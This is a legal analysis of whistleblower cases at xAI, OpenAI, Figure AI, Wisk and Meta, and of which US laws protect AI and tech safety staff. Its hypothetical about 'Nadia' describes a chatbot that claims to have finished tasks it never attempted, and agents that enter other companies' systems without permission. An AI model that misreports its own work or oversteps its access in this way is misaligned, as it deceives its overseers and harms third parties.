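Kim filed on a Tuesday, three days before SpaceX's planned initial public offering, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. The offering was expected to raise about $75 billion, according to Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026), and to value the company at about $1.77 trillion. Kim faced no legal deadline that week, because the main claim can be filed within three years and only nine months had passed.

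A company about to sell shares has reasons to settle lawsuits quickly, because it must disclose those that could matter to investors and its banks dislike late surprises. This lawsuit was probably too small to create much pressure to settle. SEC rules generally let a company leave out a damages claim worth less than 10% of its current assets, and even a $100 million verdict would be less than 0.01% of SpaceX's expected value. Three days also left little time to negotiate. Investors would have had more to worry about if Kim had asked for an order restricting Grok, because such an order could have affected future revenue.

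The offering helped Kim in other ways. Reporters covering it had a reason to mention him, and his remarks about Grok reached readers who would not have looked up an employment case in Santa Clara County. His lawyers mention the offering in the complaint and ask for punitive damages in proportion to the defendants' ability to pay. But his new job may explain the timing of the suit as much as the offering does. The Center for AI Safety had announced the job the week before, and it gave him a public platform and an employer unlikely to mind the lawsuit.

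### Court or private arbitration

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment. As of December 2026 there is no public report of their formal answer to the complaint, a ruling, a settlement or a request to move the case to arbitration, although routine filings in a county court often go unreported.

Kim's suit may be sent to arbitration. In its litigation with xAI, OpenAI (2025) told a federal court that a former xAI finance employee had filed an arbitration demand alleging unlawful activity at the company. OpenAI had an obvious interest in repeating the accusation, but the demand suggests that some xAI employment contracts contain an arbitration clause. Kim's complaint mentions an employment agreement without giving its terms. If he signed such a clause, the Federal Arbitration Act would probably require the court to enforce it, since states cannot exempt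 their own whistleblower laws from that act. Sarbanes-Oxley bars forced arbitration only for claims under that law, and Kim brings none.

A recent defeat for SpaceX shows how narrow the exceptions to arbitration agreements are. In June 2022 eight of its engineers helped write an open letter criticising Musk's sexually charged posts on Twitter, and the company fired them. They sued in 2024 under California law, and SpaceX sought arbitration under agreements that all eight had signed. On 10 November 2026 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that they could stay in open court (International Business Times UK, *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks Win Right*). The court relied on a 2022 act of Congress that lets workers with sexual harassment claims avoid arbitration. At that stage the engineers did not have to "adequately allege" harassment, a phrase quoted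 in Varona (2026), *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*. The dissenting judge objected that a worker could now escape arbitration by using "the magic words".

Kim cannot make such a claim. He alleges retaliation over a product, and the images Grok generated after he left are not harassment he experienced at work. Congress has thus made it easier to keep a harassment dispute over a chief executive's jokes in open court than a retaliation dispute over a chatbot and biological weapons.

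If the case moved to arbitration, the complaint would remain public, but Ba's testimony and the internal safety reports would probably stay private. Other engineers would also lose a public ruling on whether warnings like Kim's count as disclosures under section 1102.5, which might matter more to them than the verdict.

### The OpenAI executive who opposed "adult mode"

Ryan Beiermeister, the OpenAI safety executive whose dismissal was mentioned earlier in connection with exit agreements, was the company's vice president of product policy. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, and she spoke out against the plan. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. According to Landymore's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, she called the claim that she discriminated against a male colleague "absolutely false", and OpenAI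 said her departure "was not related to any issue she raised".

There is no public report that she has sued. If she sued under section 1102.5, she would first have to connect her objections to a law. Evidence that children could get past the age checks would have a much better chance of doing this than an argument that erotica would be bad for users, which would probably fail. OpenAI would then give a reason for the dismissal unrelated to the product. That is a more serious defence than anything Kim attributes to Ba, and the company would have to support it with clear and convincing evidence, such as the colleague's complaint and the record of any investigation. Without a lawsuit or a published inquiry, outsiders cannot tell which account is true.

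OpenAI planned to launch adult mode in the first quarter of 2026, according to Thubron's (2026) *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*. He wrote before the launch, so his report cannot show whether Beiermeister's objections affected it. An advisory council on well-being at the company had also asked OpenAI to reconsider, so even if OpenAI had changed its plans, it would be hard to say whose objection was responsible.

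## Figure AI and Wisk, two suits by safety and software staff at makers of physical machines

Kim's lawyers had to look for a law that a dangerous chatbot might break. Two engineers at companies that build AI-controlled machines have sued under the same section of the California Labor Code. Only Robert Gruendel shares that difficulty, because he worked on humanoid robots, which no American agency has to approve before sale. Briahna O'Neill worked on a pilotless air taxi, which cannot enter ordinary passenger service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. No court has tested either engineer's allegations.

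### Gruendel's impact tests and the safety plan

Figure AI, a San Jose company, builds humanoid robots that run on its own AI system, Helix. Gruendel joined in October 2024 as head of product safety. According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. Brett Adcock, the chief executive, and Kyle Edelberg, the chief engineer, approved his first plan to fix this. They also told him they disliked written product requirements, and he replied that this was abnormal in machinery safety.

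In early 2025 Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in people's homes. Gruendel wrote a safety plan, which two prospective investors later saw. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports Gruendel's claim that the company "gutted" the plan the same month it closed a large funding round. He says he warned the company's leaders that this "could be interpreted as fraudulent".

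On 28 July 2025 Gruendel measured how hard the Figure 02 robot could hit. He alleges that it struck with twenty times the force that causes pain, which he calculated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. DigiconAsia reports that the pain threshold came from ISO 15066, an international specification for robots that work beside people. Gruendel says he wrote to Adcock that the robot could cause "severe permanent injury" and got no answer. In another incident, a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and punched a steel refrigerator door, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep. Landymore reports in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* that in August Gruendel found that one of the robot's safety features had been removed because Edelberg disliked how it looked.

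Figure fired Gruendel on 2 September. It cited a "change in business direction", according to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, but a spokesperson later told CNBC that the reason was "poor performance" and called his allegations "falsehoods". When an employer changes its stated reason, a jury may infer that it is hiding the real one. Figure had also given Gruendel a $10,000 raise and a warm review five weeks before firing him. The company's lawyers can quote a June LinkedIn post in which he praised its "safety-forward approach", but he was writing about the battery.

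He sued in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), and wants damages and a jury trial. As of December 2026, the press has not reported a formal answer or counterclaim from Figure, a settlement or a ruling. A federal defendant normally has 21 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so Figure has probably filed a response.

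### The software tests at Wisk

Wisk, which Boeing has wholly owned since 2023, is developing a pilotless four-seat electric aircraft that takes off vertically. O'Neill led the integration of the aircraft's flight and navigation software. AIN's *Wisk and Boeing Sued over eVTOL Software Safety Claims* (2026) reports her allegation that the flight software had about 1,200 known defects by January 2025, against 12 to 15 in the ground-control software her own team had built. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because defect counts depend on a program's size and how hard people look for faults. More tellingly, she alleges that the team responsible for the flight software had done no unit testing, in which programmers check each small piece of code before combining the pieces.

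Wisk planned the first flight of its sixth-generation aircraft for May 2025. O'Neill proposed a longer testing schedule, but the chief technology officer allegedly declined to authorise it. The head of aircraft development, Guillaume Beauchamp, suggested hiring 100 engineers and adding weekend shifts. O'Neill says the director in charge of the flight software eventually decided to test less and keep the date.

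O'Neill filed two internal safety reports, in February and on 19 March. In the second she wrote that the cuts violated DO-178C, the standard the FAA recognises for aviation software. Wisk fired her 12 days later. Her manager cited "program delays" and an "environment that hinders collaboration". If the tests she had asked for caused those delays, her manager came close to conceding her case.

She may also have helpful witnesses. The Spokesman-Review's *Wisk, Boeing’s air taxi firm, rushed software testing, ex-employee claims* reports that colleagues protested to management after the firing and that a senior engineer wrote to the chief executive at the time, "Our software is in a terrible state." Wisk and Boeing have declined to comment on the lawsuit.

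O'Neill sued both companies on 29 June 2026 in Santa Clara County, where Kim had filed his case three weeks earlier. She relies on the general whistleblower statute and on section 6310 of the Labor Code, which protects complaints about unsafe working conditions. She also alleges sex discrimination and retaliation connected to her pregnancy and maternity leave. She is asking for compensation but not for her job back. The court scheduled a case management conference, a routine hearing about the timetable, for 2 December, and there is no public report of a ruling.

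### How the software standard helps O'Neill

DO-178C sorts aircraft software into five levels by what would happen if it failed. The top level is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Its developer must meet 71 objectives, such as tracing tests to written requirements and showing that the tests exercised the code thoroughly. Flight-control software for a passenger aircraft without a pilot almost certainly belongs at that level.

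This means a court doesn't have to decide how much testing is enough, the question that makes AI safety cases so hard. O'Neill's lawyers can compare Wisk's test records with the list. They can also show that she named the standard while she still worked there, whereas Kim may struggle to prove that he had any particular law in mind when he warned xAI.

Wisk still has a reasonable defence. DO-178C is an industry standard, not a regulation, and the FAA accepts other ways of showing that software is safe. It also lets companies fly prototypes under experimental certificates without proving that the design meets certification standards. Beauchamp told AIN in March 2026 that the current prototypes were "company conforming", meaning that Wisk built them without the extra oversight that FAA-conforming aircraft need. Wisk could therefore argue that testing less before a prototype's flight broke no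 rule. O'Neill can answer that she had reasonable cause to believe it did, because Wisk intended to certify this aircraft type.

A federal standard can also let the employer argue that federal law displaces the state claim. In *Ventress v. Japan Airlines* (2014), a federal appeals court rejected a flight engineer's California retaliation claims because a jury would have had to judge a pilot's medical fitness, a matter for federal regulation. The judges said they were not ruling out every such claim, and California state courts do not have to follow the decision. O'Neill would be safer asking a jury to decide why Wisk fired her than whether its software was fit to fly.

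Because she worked in aviation, she also had places to take the warning. She used Wisk's formal safety-reporting system and went to its head of safety. The FAA also accepts reports from industry employees, though neither AIN nor The Spokesman-Review mentions that she contacted it. At Figure, Gruendel was the head of safety, and he had to create his own survey so that workers could report near misses anonymously.

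The FAA's greatest advantage is that it can keep an aircraft out of service without winning a lawsuit. The agency can withhold Wisk's certificate until the company shows that its design is safe, much as the nuclear regulator kept the Millstone power plant closed in the 1990s. If O'Neill's information reached the FAA, officials could ask for the missing test records without deciding whether Wisk had treated her fairly.

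FAA certification does not guarantee that an aircraft is safe, however. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 Max before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and the agency later found that managers had pressed engineers to limit safety analysis and testing. The FAA relies heavily on information from the manufacturer, so it may need an employee to point out what is missing. Wisk may also carry passengers before full certification. The FAA chose the company for a pilot program that allows limited commercial flights, and in April 2026 a Wisk executive did not rule out passenger flights within the program's three years.

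### Whether the federal aviation statute covers Wisk

In 2000 Congress passed an aviation whistleblower law, usually called AIR21. It protects employees who report a suspected violation of an FAA order, regulation or standard to their employer or the government. The word "standard" could help someone in O'Neill's position, since DO-178C is not a regulation. At first the law covered only airlines and their contractors. In 2020, after the 737 Max crashes, Congress extended it to companies that hold FAA certificates for aircraft designs, production or airworthiness, and to their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers.

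The statute plainly covers Boeing. Wisk is a harder case because the FAA has not certified its design. An employee could argue that an experimental certificate for a prototype is enough, since it is a kind of airworthiness certificate. She could also argue that Wisk does safety-sensitive design work for Boeing, but the statute refers to work done by contract, and Boeing's ownership of Wisk is not a contract. O'Neill's best argument might be that Boeing was her employer too. She alleges in her state lawsuit that Boeing had "significant control" over Wisk and that about a quarter of Wisk's workforce in July 2025 was on loan from Boeing.

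Coverage is therefore plausible but uncertain. An engineer at an independent air-taxi start-up would have only the first argument. The law is least certain during early development, when the company can still fix the software relatively cheaply.

An employee must file an AIR21 complaint with the Labor Department within 90 days of the retaliation. O'Neill's deadline passed around the end of June 2025, a year before she sued, and the claims that AIN describes are all under California law. A state lawsuit offers her a jury and possible punitive damages, neither of which AIR21 provides. But the Labor Department must notify the FAA of every AIR21 complaint, so a dispute about a job reaches the agency that can investigate the aircraft. A California court doesn't have to notify the FAA, though O'Neill can still write to the agency herself.

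Boeing's own workers often file federal whistleblower complaints. OSHA has received 32 about the company since 2020, according to The Next Web's *Boeing’s autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit* (2026).

### What Gruendel can use instead

Gruendel can compare his measurements with a number in ISO 15066, but the specification is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it. DigiconAsia reports that his lawyers instead cite workplace safety law. OSHA has no specific standard for robots, but federal law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. A robot punching a steel door next to an employee is good evidence of such a hazard.

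A California regulation may fit even better. It requires every employer to have a written injury prevention program, with procedures for identifying hazards and a way for workers to report them without fear of reprisal. If Figure had no safety procedures or incident reports when Gruendel arrived, it was probably already breaking this rule. Gruendel would not need to predict an accident, whereas Kim had to predict what Grok might help someone do.

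These rules protect people at work, though. An inspector could require barriers around the robots in Figure's laboratory, but could not stop the company from leasing one to a family. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has authority over products in the home and can seek a recall, but it does not approve robots before they go on sale. A 2008 federal law protects manufacturers' employees who report suspected violations of the commission's rules, but it would have been hard to apply in summer 2025 because Figure was not yet supplying households.

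Gruendel's warning about the investors may be the easiest to connect to a binding law, since the federal ban on misleading investors covers private companies like Figure. Figure could reply that it meant to follow the safety plan when it presented it and changed its mind later, which would not usually be fraud, but his suspicion may still have been reasonable. If he wins on this ground, the law will have protected him for defending investors, though his warning about fractured skulls will still be harder to connect to a law.

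### Later robots and a later first flight

Figure introduced Figure 03 in October 2025, after it fired Gruendel but before he sued. Figure says it designed the robot for the home, with foam to protect against pinching, soft textile covers and 9% less mass than Figure 02. At the same speed, a robot that is 9% lighter carries 9% less energy into a collision, which is a small reduction for a blow twenty times the pain threshold. The padding might help more. Gruendel's warnings may have influenced the design, but there is no public evidence that they did, and the lawsuit came too late to influence it.

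The lawsuit has not visibly slowed Figure. By April 2026 the company had delivered more than 350 of the new robots, and in May Adcock said it would soon lease them to households for about $600 a month. In September Figure melted down most of its Figure 02 robots, saying it wanted to protect its hardware designs. If Gruendel's case was still pending, the company had a duty to preserve relevant evidence, which could include the robot he tested. It is not publicly known whether Figure kept that robot.

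Despite the alleged cuts to testing, Wisk's aircraft first flew in December 2025, seven months after its May target. A second prototype flew in May 2026. O'Neill sued after both flights, so the lawsuit cannot have caused the delay. Her internal warnings might have, but it is at least as likely that the software wasn't ready, as she and the senior engineer had said. Wisk has not said whether it used the extra months to run the tests she wanted.

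## Baig v. Meta, securities law and the Labor Department as first judge

Kim, Gruendel and O'Neill all sued under California law. Attaullah Baig, who worked on security at the messaging service WhatsApp, sued under federal law, which let him treat a failure of safety or security as a deception of investors. WhatsApp belongs to Meta, which also develops AI models, but Baig's case concerns the security of users' data, not AI. Engineers at any AI developer with listed shares could still bring the same kind of claim. A federal court has already ruled on Baig's claim three times.

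### Baig's warnings and his dismissal

Baig joined WhatsApp in September 2021. According to CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation* (2025), he alleges that a simulated attack by staff showed that about 1,500 engineers could move or steal users' data without leaving a trace. He believed this broke a 2020 order of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, under which the company had paid a $5 billion penalty and promised stronger privacy protection. In 2022 he told executives that WhatsApp had ten security engineers, while companies of similar size had around 200. He also claims that hackers were taking over about 100,000 accounts a day.

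Baig says that three days after he first raised his concerns, his supervisor, who had praised his focus three months earlier, told him he was "not performing well". Some executives seem to have taken the warnings seriously. Baig says that in one meeting, WhatsApp's head of public policy compared the possible consequences to those Twitter faced after its security chief, Peiter Zatko, accused it of similar failures.

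In January 2024 Baig wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, alleging that the central security team had falsified reports. In November he sent the SEC a tip saying Meta had failed to tell investors about serious security risks, and in December he told Zuckerberg he had done so. In January 2025 he complained to OSHA of retaliation. Meta fired him in February, citing poor performance, and he sued on 8 September.

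Meta called this "a familiar playbook" in which a poor performer goes public with distorted claims. It also denied Baig's claim that he had been head of security. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) reports that his lawyer responded with emails in which Meta employees called him head of security. His title may affect how much a jury trusts him, but the law protects employees of any rank.

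Baig wants his job back with full seniority, lost pay, and damages for distress and other losses. None of this would change how WhatsApp stores data. The FTC has authority over data storage, but Congress has never passed a whistleblower law for people who report breaches of the agency's privacy orders. Baig could use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act instead because Meta has public shareholders.

### How OSHA handles a claim

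Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It protects whistleblowers at companies with publicly registered securities and at subsidiaries, such as WhatsApp, whose results appear in the parent's accounts. The employee can report to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The report must concern mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of any SEC rule or of any federal law against defrauding shareholders.

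An employee has 180 days from the retaliation to complain to OSHA. For retaliation over ordinary workplace safety, workers have only 30 days and cannot sue on their own if the agency drops the case, according to OSHA's *How We Investigate Whistleblower Complaints under the OSH Act* (2025).

OSHA's *Whistleblower Investigations Manual* (2022) describes the procedure for both kinds of complaint. In a Sarbanes-Oxley case, the investigator first checks whether the employee has alleged a protected report, an employer who knew of it or suspected it, a punishment, and circumstances that suggest a link between the report and the punishment. If any of these is missing, OSHA dismisses the complaint without a full investigation. Otherwise, it takes evidence from both sides and is supposed to issue findings within 60 days. It can order the company to reinstate the employee during an appeal. Either side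 then has 30 days to request a hearing before one of the Labor Department's administrative law judges, whose decision can be appealed to the department's review board.

If the department has not issued a final decision after 180 days, the employee can start again in federal court, with a jury. A finding under appeal isn't final, so Baig could sue even though OSHA had dismissed his complaint. An employee who moves to court cannot then return to the department. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions* describes a case under a similar antitrust law in which a worker told the administrative judge that he had gone to court, and the judge closed the department's case three days later.

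Meta gave reporters two letters to show that OSHA had cleared it. In the first, dated 13 February 2025, OSHA wrote that Baig's belief that he was reporting a violation was probably not objectively reasonable. It added that documents he supplied showed that Meta had repeatedly raised concerns about his performance or behaviour. In the second, dated 14 April, OSHA dismissed his complaint and told him he could appeal.

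The February letter is weak evidence about the firing. OSHA wrote it before Baig filed his second complaint, about losing his job, so it can only have dealt with his earlier treatment. Its reasoning also depends on why his supervisor began criticising his work. If the supervisor did so because Baig had complained, the poor reviews were part of the retaliation and can't be an innocent explanation for it.

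OSHA has limited capacity to settle such questions. It handles complaints under more than 20 whistleblower laws, covering industries from trucking to nuclear power. In 2020 the Labor Department's inspector general found that the agency took an average of 279 days to close an investigation. Its whistleblower staff had fallen from 126 to 120 the year before, and complaints then rose by about 30% early in the pandemic. At that pace, a developer could release several new models before OSHA finished investigating a complaint about an earlier one.

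Few employees won in the Act's early years. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), a study of the first three years by law professor Richard Moberly, found that OSHA decided for the employee in 3.6% of cases and administrative law judges in 6.5%. These figures are old and leave out settlements, which can also pay employees. But Moberly's explanation fits Baig's experience well. He concluded that employees mostly lost because officials read the law's coverage narrowly, before anyone had seriously examined why the company fired them.

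### Three rulings in eight months

On 23 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed Baig's suit but allowed him to file a new version. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), she found that he had not adequately alleged that he had reported securities fraud, wire fraud or violations of the SEC's rules on cybersecurity disclosures.

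Federal courts in California don't require an employee to prove fraud, but under *Van Asdale v. International Game Technology* (2009) the employee's theory must at least approximate the elements of fraud, such as a false statement that would matter to investors and that the company made knowingly or recklessly. Baig had described the security flaws at length, but he lacked facts "approximating a misrepresentation by Meta", according to the ruling as quoted by Li (2026) on the labour-law site OnLabor. Beeler also found Baig's tip to the SEC too thin to count as protected activity.

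Baig's second theory relied on the law that requires listed companies to keep proper internal accounting controls. The judge held that reports about cybersecurity don't relate to those controls, according to *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now* (Gina Kim, 2026). A New York judge had rejected much the same theory in 2024, when the SEC itself used it against the software company SolarWinds. The theory probably won't help AI engineers either, because a court that doesn't treat the system guarding customers' data as an accounting control is unlikely to treat a test for dangerous answers as one.

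Baig rewrote his complaint, and in September the court let part of it go ahead, finding he had plausibly alleged that he made protected reports that Meta broke SEC rules (Berg, 2026, *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*). Meta then shifted to arguing that the fourth version of the complaint still didn't show that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his reports (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*). On 27 November the court disagreed and ruled that Meta and three executives must face the claim. It found Baig had plausibly alleged that they knew of or suspected his reports that Meta misled investors about its privacy programme (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*).

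Twenty-one months after losing his job, Baig has established that his allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim, but he still has to prove them.

The dispute over who knew what poses a problem for employees who want to report anonymously. The SEC accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer, and a manager who doesn't know about a tip cannot punish an employee for it. But if the company fires her anyway, she may be unable to show that anyone suspected her. Baig avoided much of this difficulty by telling Zuckerberg about his tip, but this also identified him to the company as the source.

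### What the Supreme Court has added

Three Supreme Court rulings determine who can use these laws. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), two employees of private firms that managed Fidelity's mutual funds had reported suspicions that investors were being given inaccurate information. The funds were public but had no employees of their own. The Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of a public company's private contractors. A tester at a private firm that a listed developer hires to examine its models could therefore have a claim. Several lower courts have since limited the ruling to contractors' employees who report fraud connected with the public company. Under that limit, the ruling would not protect the tester if she reported fraud by her own firm that was unconnected with the developer.

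The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, added a second and more generous retaliation claim. Paul Somers, the plaintiff in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), had reported suspected violations to senior managers but not to the SEC, and his employer fired him. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
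|---|---|---|
| Employers | Listed companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Any employer |
| Who must receive the report | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation |
| Usual deadline | 180 days | Six years |
| First judge | OSHA | A federal court |
| Lost pay | Single | Double |
| Forced arbitration | Barred | Allowed, in the appeals courts that have decided |

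The ruling matters most at developers without listed shares. Suppose a researcher at OpenAI believes the company has misled its private investors about a model. Dodd-Frank protects her if she writes to the SEC first. If she tells only her manager and he fires her the next day, neither federal law protects her. Her lawyer would have to advise her to report to the SEC before she tells the people who could fix the model fastest, or at the same time.

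In the third ruling, *Murray v. UBS*, the Supreme Court held that employees don't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. UBS had fired Trevor Murray, a research strategist, in 2012. A jury awarded him nearly $1 million in damages, and he was also due $1.77 million in lawyers' fees and costs, according to SHRM, an association of human-resources managers. In 2025, after Murray's win in the Supreme Court, an appeals court threw out the verdict again because the trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect" UBS's decision.

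### A false statement about AI safety

Baig's first defeat shows what an AI engineer would need: something the company told investors, or left out, that her knowledge makes misleading.

Suppose that Nadia's employer has listed shares and that her chatbot still claims to have finished tasks it never attempted. If the annual report says only that the company is "deeply committed to safety", she has very little to base a complaint on, because courts treat such phrases as vague praise that no sensible investor relies on. A sentence such as "we release a model only after it passes our tests for accurate reporting of its own actions" would help her far more, because it describes a fact and she has the results of the failed test. She would still need to explain why the fault matters to investors, which is easier if the chatbot earns most of the company's revenue than if it is a minor experiment.

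A warning about a risk can also mislead. In its long list of risks for investors, a listed AI developer might write that its agents "could" enter other companies' systems without permission. If the company knows they already have, an investor may wrongly conclude that the danger is still hypothetical. In 2023 a federal appeals court accepted this kind of argument against Facebook, now Meta, over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The company had described misuse of users' data as something that might happen, when it already had. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but then dismissed the appeal without ruling.

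The Facebook case also shows the limits of the argument. In February 2026 the trial judge let investors proceed over Cambridge Analytica's original misuse of data in 2015, but not over its continued misuse. According to MLex's *Meta must face narrowed claims in US securities litigation, judge rules* (2026), he also excluded the company's statements about its internal investigation and some of its risk warnings. The investors had bought their shares between February 2017 and July 2018 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026), and about eight years later the court was still deciding which statements they could sue over.

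The SEC has already punished false claims about what AI can do. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation, which sold an AI voice system for drive-through restaurants, had claimed to eliminate human order-taking when most orders still needed human help. A false claim that a model had passed its safety tests would be similar. But an AI engineer lacks one advantage that Baig had, because no SEC rule requires a developer to describe its tests for dangerous model behaviour. Baig's surviving theory is that Meta broke SEC rules, which since 2023 have required listed companies to describe how they manage serious cybersecurity risks. Nadia would have to allege fraud or a breach of the general duty to disclose significant risks.

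Much of what safety researchers say at work doesn't resemble an accusation of fraud. They argue that a test was too short or that a launch should wait. *Federal judge tosses SOX whistleblower retaliation claim* (2026), a report on another failed suit, quotes Rubin, a Boston lawyer who defends employers, as saying that "people argue over expectations and strategy all the time at work". He found it hard to say when such an argument becomes an allegation of fraud. Nadia would be safer if her warning also said that launching with these results would make what the company told investors false.

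Even then, the law would require the company only to be honest with investors. It could tell them that the chatbot sometimes lies about its work and keep selling it. Some customers might then leave, but the SEC has no power to decide that a model is too dangerous to release.

### What a stock-market listing changes for staff

Sarbanes-Oxley has long covered the staff of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It has also covered SpaceX's staff, including those at xAI, since June 2026, and Anthropic planned to come under the Act in November. OpenAI's confidential draft filing doesn't bring its staff under the Act, because coverage begins when a company's registration with the SEC takes effect. Coverage therefore came far too late for Kim.

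An engineer in Kim's position today could keep a Sarbanes-Oxley claim out of private arbitration, even if her contract requires arbitration. She would also have more statements to compare with her test results, because a listed company must publish regular reports, and its chief executive and finance chief must personally certify them. The law also requires the board's audit committee to accept anonymous employee complaints, but only about accounting and auditing.

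Listing on a stock exchange also weakens threats like OpenAI's to shut a former employee out of its share sales, because a company has much less control over who can sell publicly traded shares. Early holders usually still have to wait about six months to sell. But an employee who knows about a serious hidden danger may break the law by selling before the public learns of it, and her savings may shrink once the danger is known.

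Courts have generally held that Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't protect whistleblowers who work outside the United States, which would exclude most of Google DeepMind's researchers in London. But in March 2025 a federal court in Washington State refused to dismiss the claim of an American who worked in South Korea for a subsidiary of the retailer Coupang, according to Proskauer's *Washington Federal Court Refuses to Dismiss SOX Whistleblower Claim* (2025). He said he had pushed the company to disclose to the SEC its dealings with Iranian entities.

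### Rewards from the SEC

Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC also pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their tips lead to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. The information must be original, and they must offer it before officials ask for it. SEC Rule 21F-17 bars employers from making staff give up these payments.

In the year to September 2024, the SEC received almost 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two people, and awarded about $255 million to 47 whistleblowers. Getting an award often takes several years. The agency first has to investigate and win or settle its case. It then posts a notice, and whistleblowers have 90 days to apply before officials decide who gets an award and how much. A dismissed employee needs another source of income in the meantime.

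The size of the reward depends on the penalty, so it favours reports of deceptions that have already happened. If Nadia persuades her company to delay the launch and correct its annual report, investors lose nothing, the SEC has no reason to impose a penalty, and she earns no reward, even though this was the most useful thing she could have done.

### Developers that sell to the government

AI developers that sell to the government are also subject to the False Claims Act. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Act, a Civil War law aimed at dishonest army suppliers, lets a private person bring a qui tam suit on the government's behalf when a company, whether private or listed, makes false claims for public money. The company may have to pay three times the government's loss, and the person who sued receives 15%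 to 30% of the recovery. Employees who face retaliation can also sue for double back pay without first filing a complaint with OSHA.

An employee of an AI company would have a good case if, for example, a government contract required certain safety tests and the company billed for the model after certifying tests it had never run. Under *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the breach must be important enough to affect the government's decision to pay. If officials already know about the missing tests and keep paying, the claim will probably fail. If they don't know, they learn about them from the suit and can stop using the model without waiting for a verdict.

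The employee files under seal so that the Justice Department can investigate without the company or the public knowing about the suit. The seal lasts at least 60 days and often years, and during that time the employee cannot use the lawsuit to warn anyone else.

A software case shows how slowly this can work. In 2008 James Glenn, who worked for a Danish Cisco reseller, found that hackers could take over Cisco video surveillance software that American government agencies used. He reported the flaw, lost his job the next year and filed a qui tam suit in 2011. Cisco advised customers to move to a corrected version in 2013, about five years after Glenn found the flaw. It ended sales of the older versions by September 2014 and paid $8.6 million to settle in 2019. The suit was pending when Cisco changed the product, and may have hastened the correction.

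Qui tam suits now face a constitutional challenge. In September 2024 Kathryn Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, dismissed a health-care case, *Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*, ruling that a private person who sues for the United States exercises the power of a federal officer without having been properly appointed. The government appealed. Earlier appeals courts had upheld such suits, largely because the Justice Department can take over a case or end it. If higher courts adopted Mizelle's view, an AI developer's employee could still give her evidence to the department, but she could no longer pursue the case herself if officials declined to.

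## SpaceX, Google and the National Labor Relations Board

Kim, Gruendel, O'Neill and Baig each sued alone and had to connect a warning to a law the company might be breaking. Employees who protest together can avoid that requirement. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector workers who act together over their working conditions, with or without a union, even if the employer has broken no other law. The Act calls such joint action "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". A worker punished for it has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the Act.

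Activity is concerted when an employee acts with colleagues, speaks for them or tries to get them to act. An engineer who complains only about her own workload usually has no protection, but she may be protected if she and two colleagues agree on the complaint first. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court protected seven non-union workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop.

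The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct others. It also excludes independent contractors, and in *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974) the Supreme Court added managers who shape company policy. At an AI developer, these exclusions leave out many of the people who know most about a coming release, such as the head of a testing team. Gruendel, who wrote Figure's safety plan, was probably a manager in this sense.

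### Working conditions and dangers to the public

The Act may still not protect employees who jointly warn about a dangerous product. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court let employees appeal to legislators and the public, but said that at some point the connection to their own interests as employees becomes too weak for the Act to apply. The Board found no such connection in *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), in which nurses had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The nurses worked in the same heat, but the Board decided they had called on behalf of the patients.

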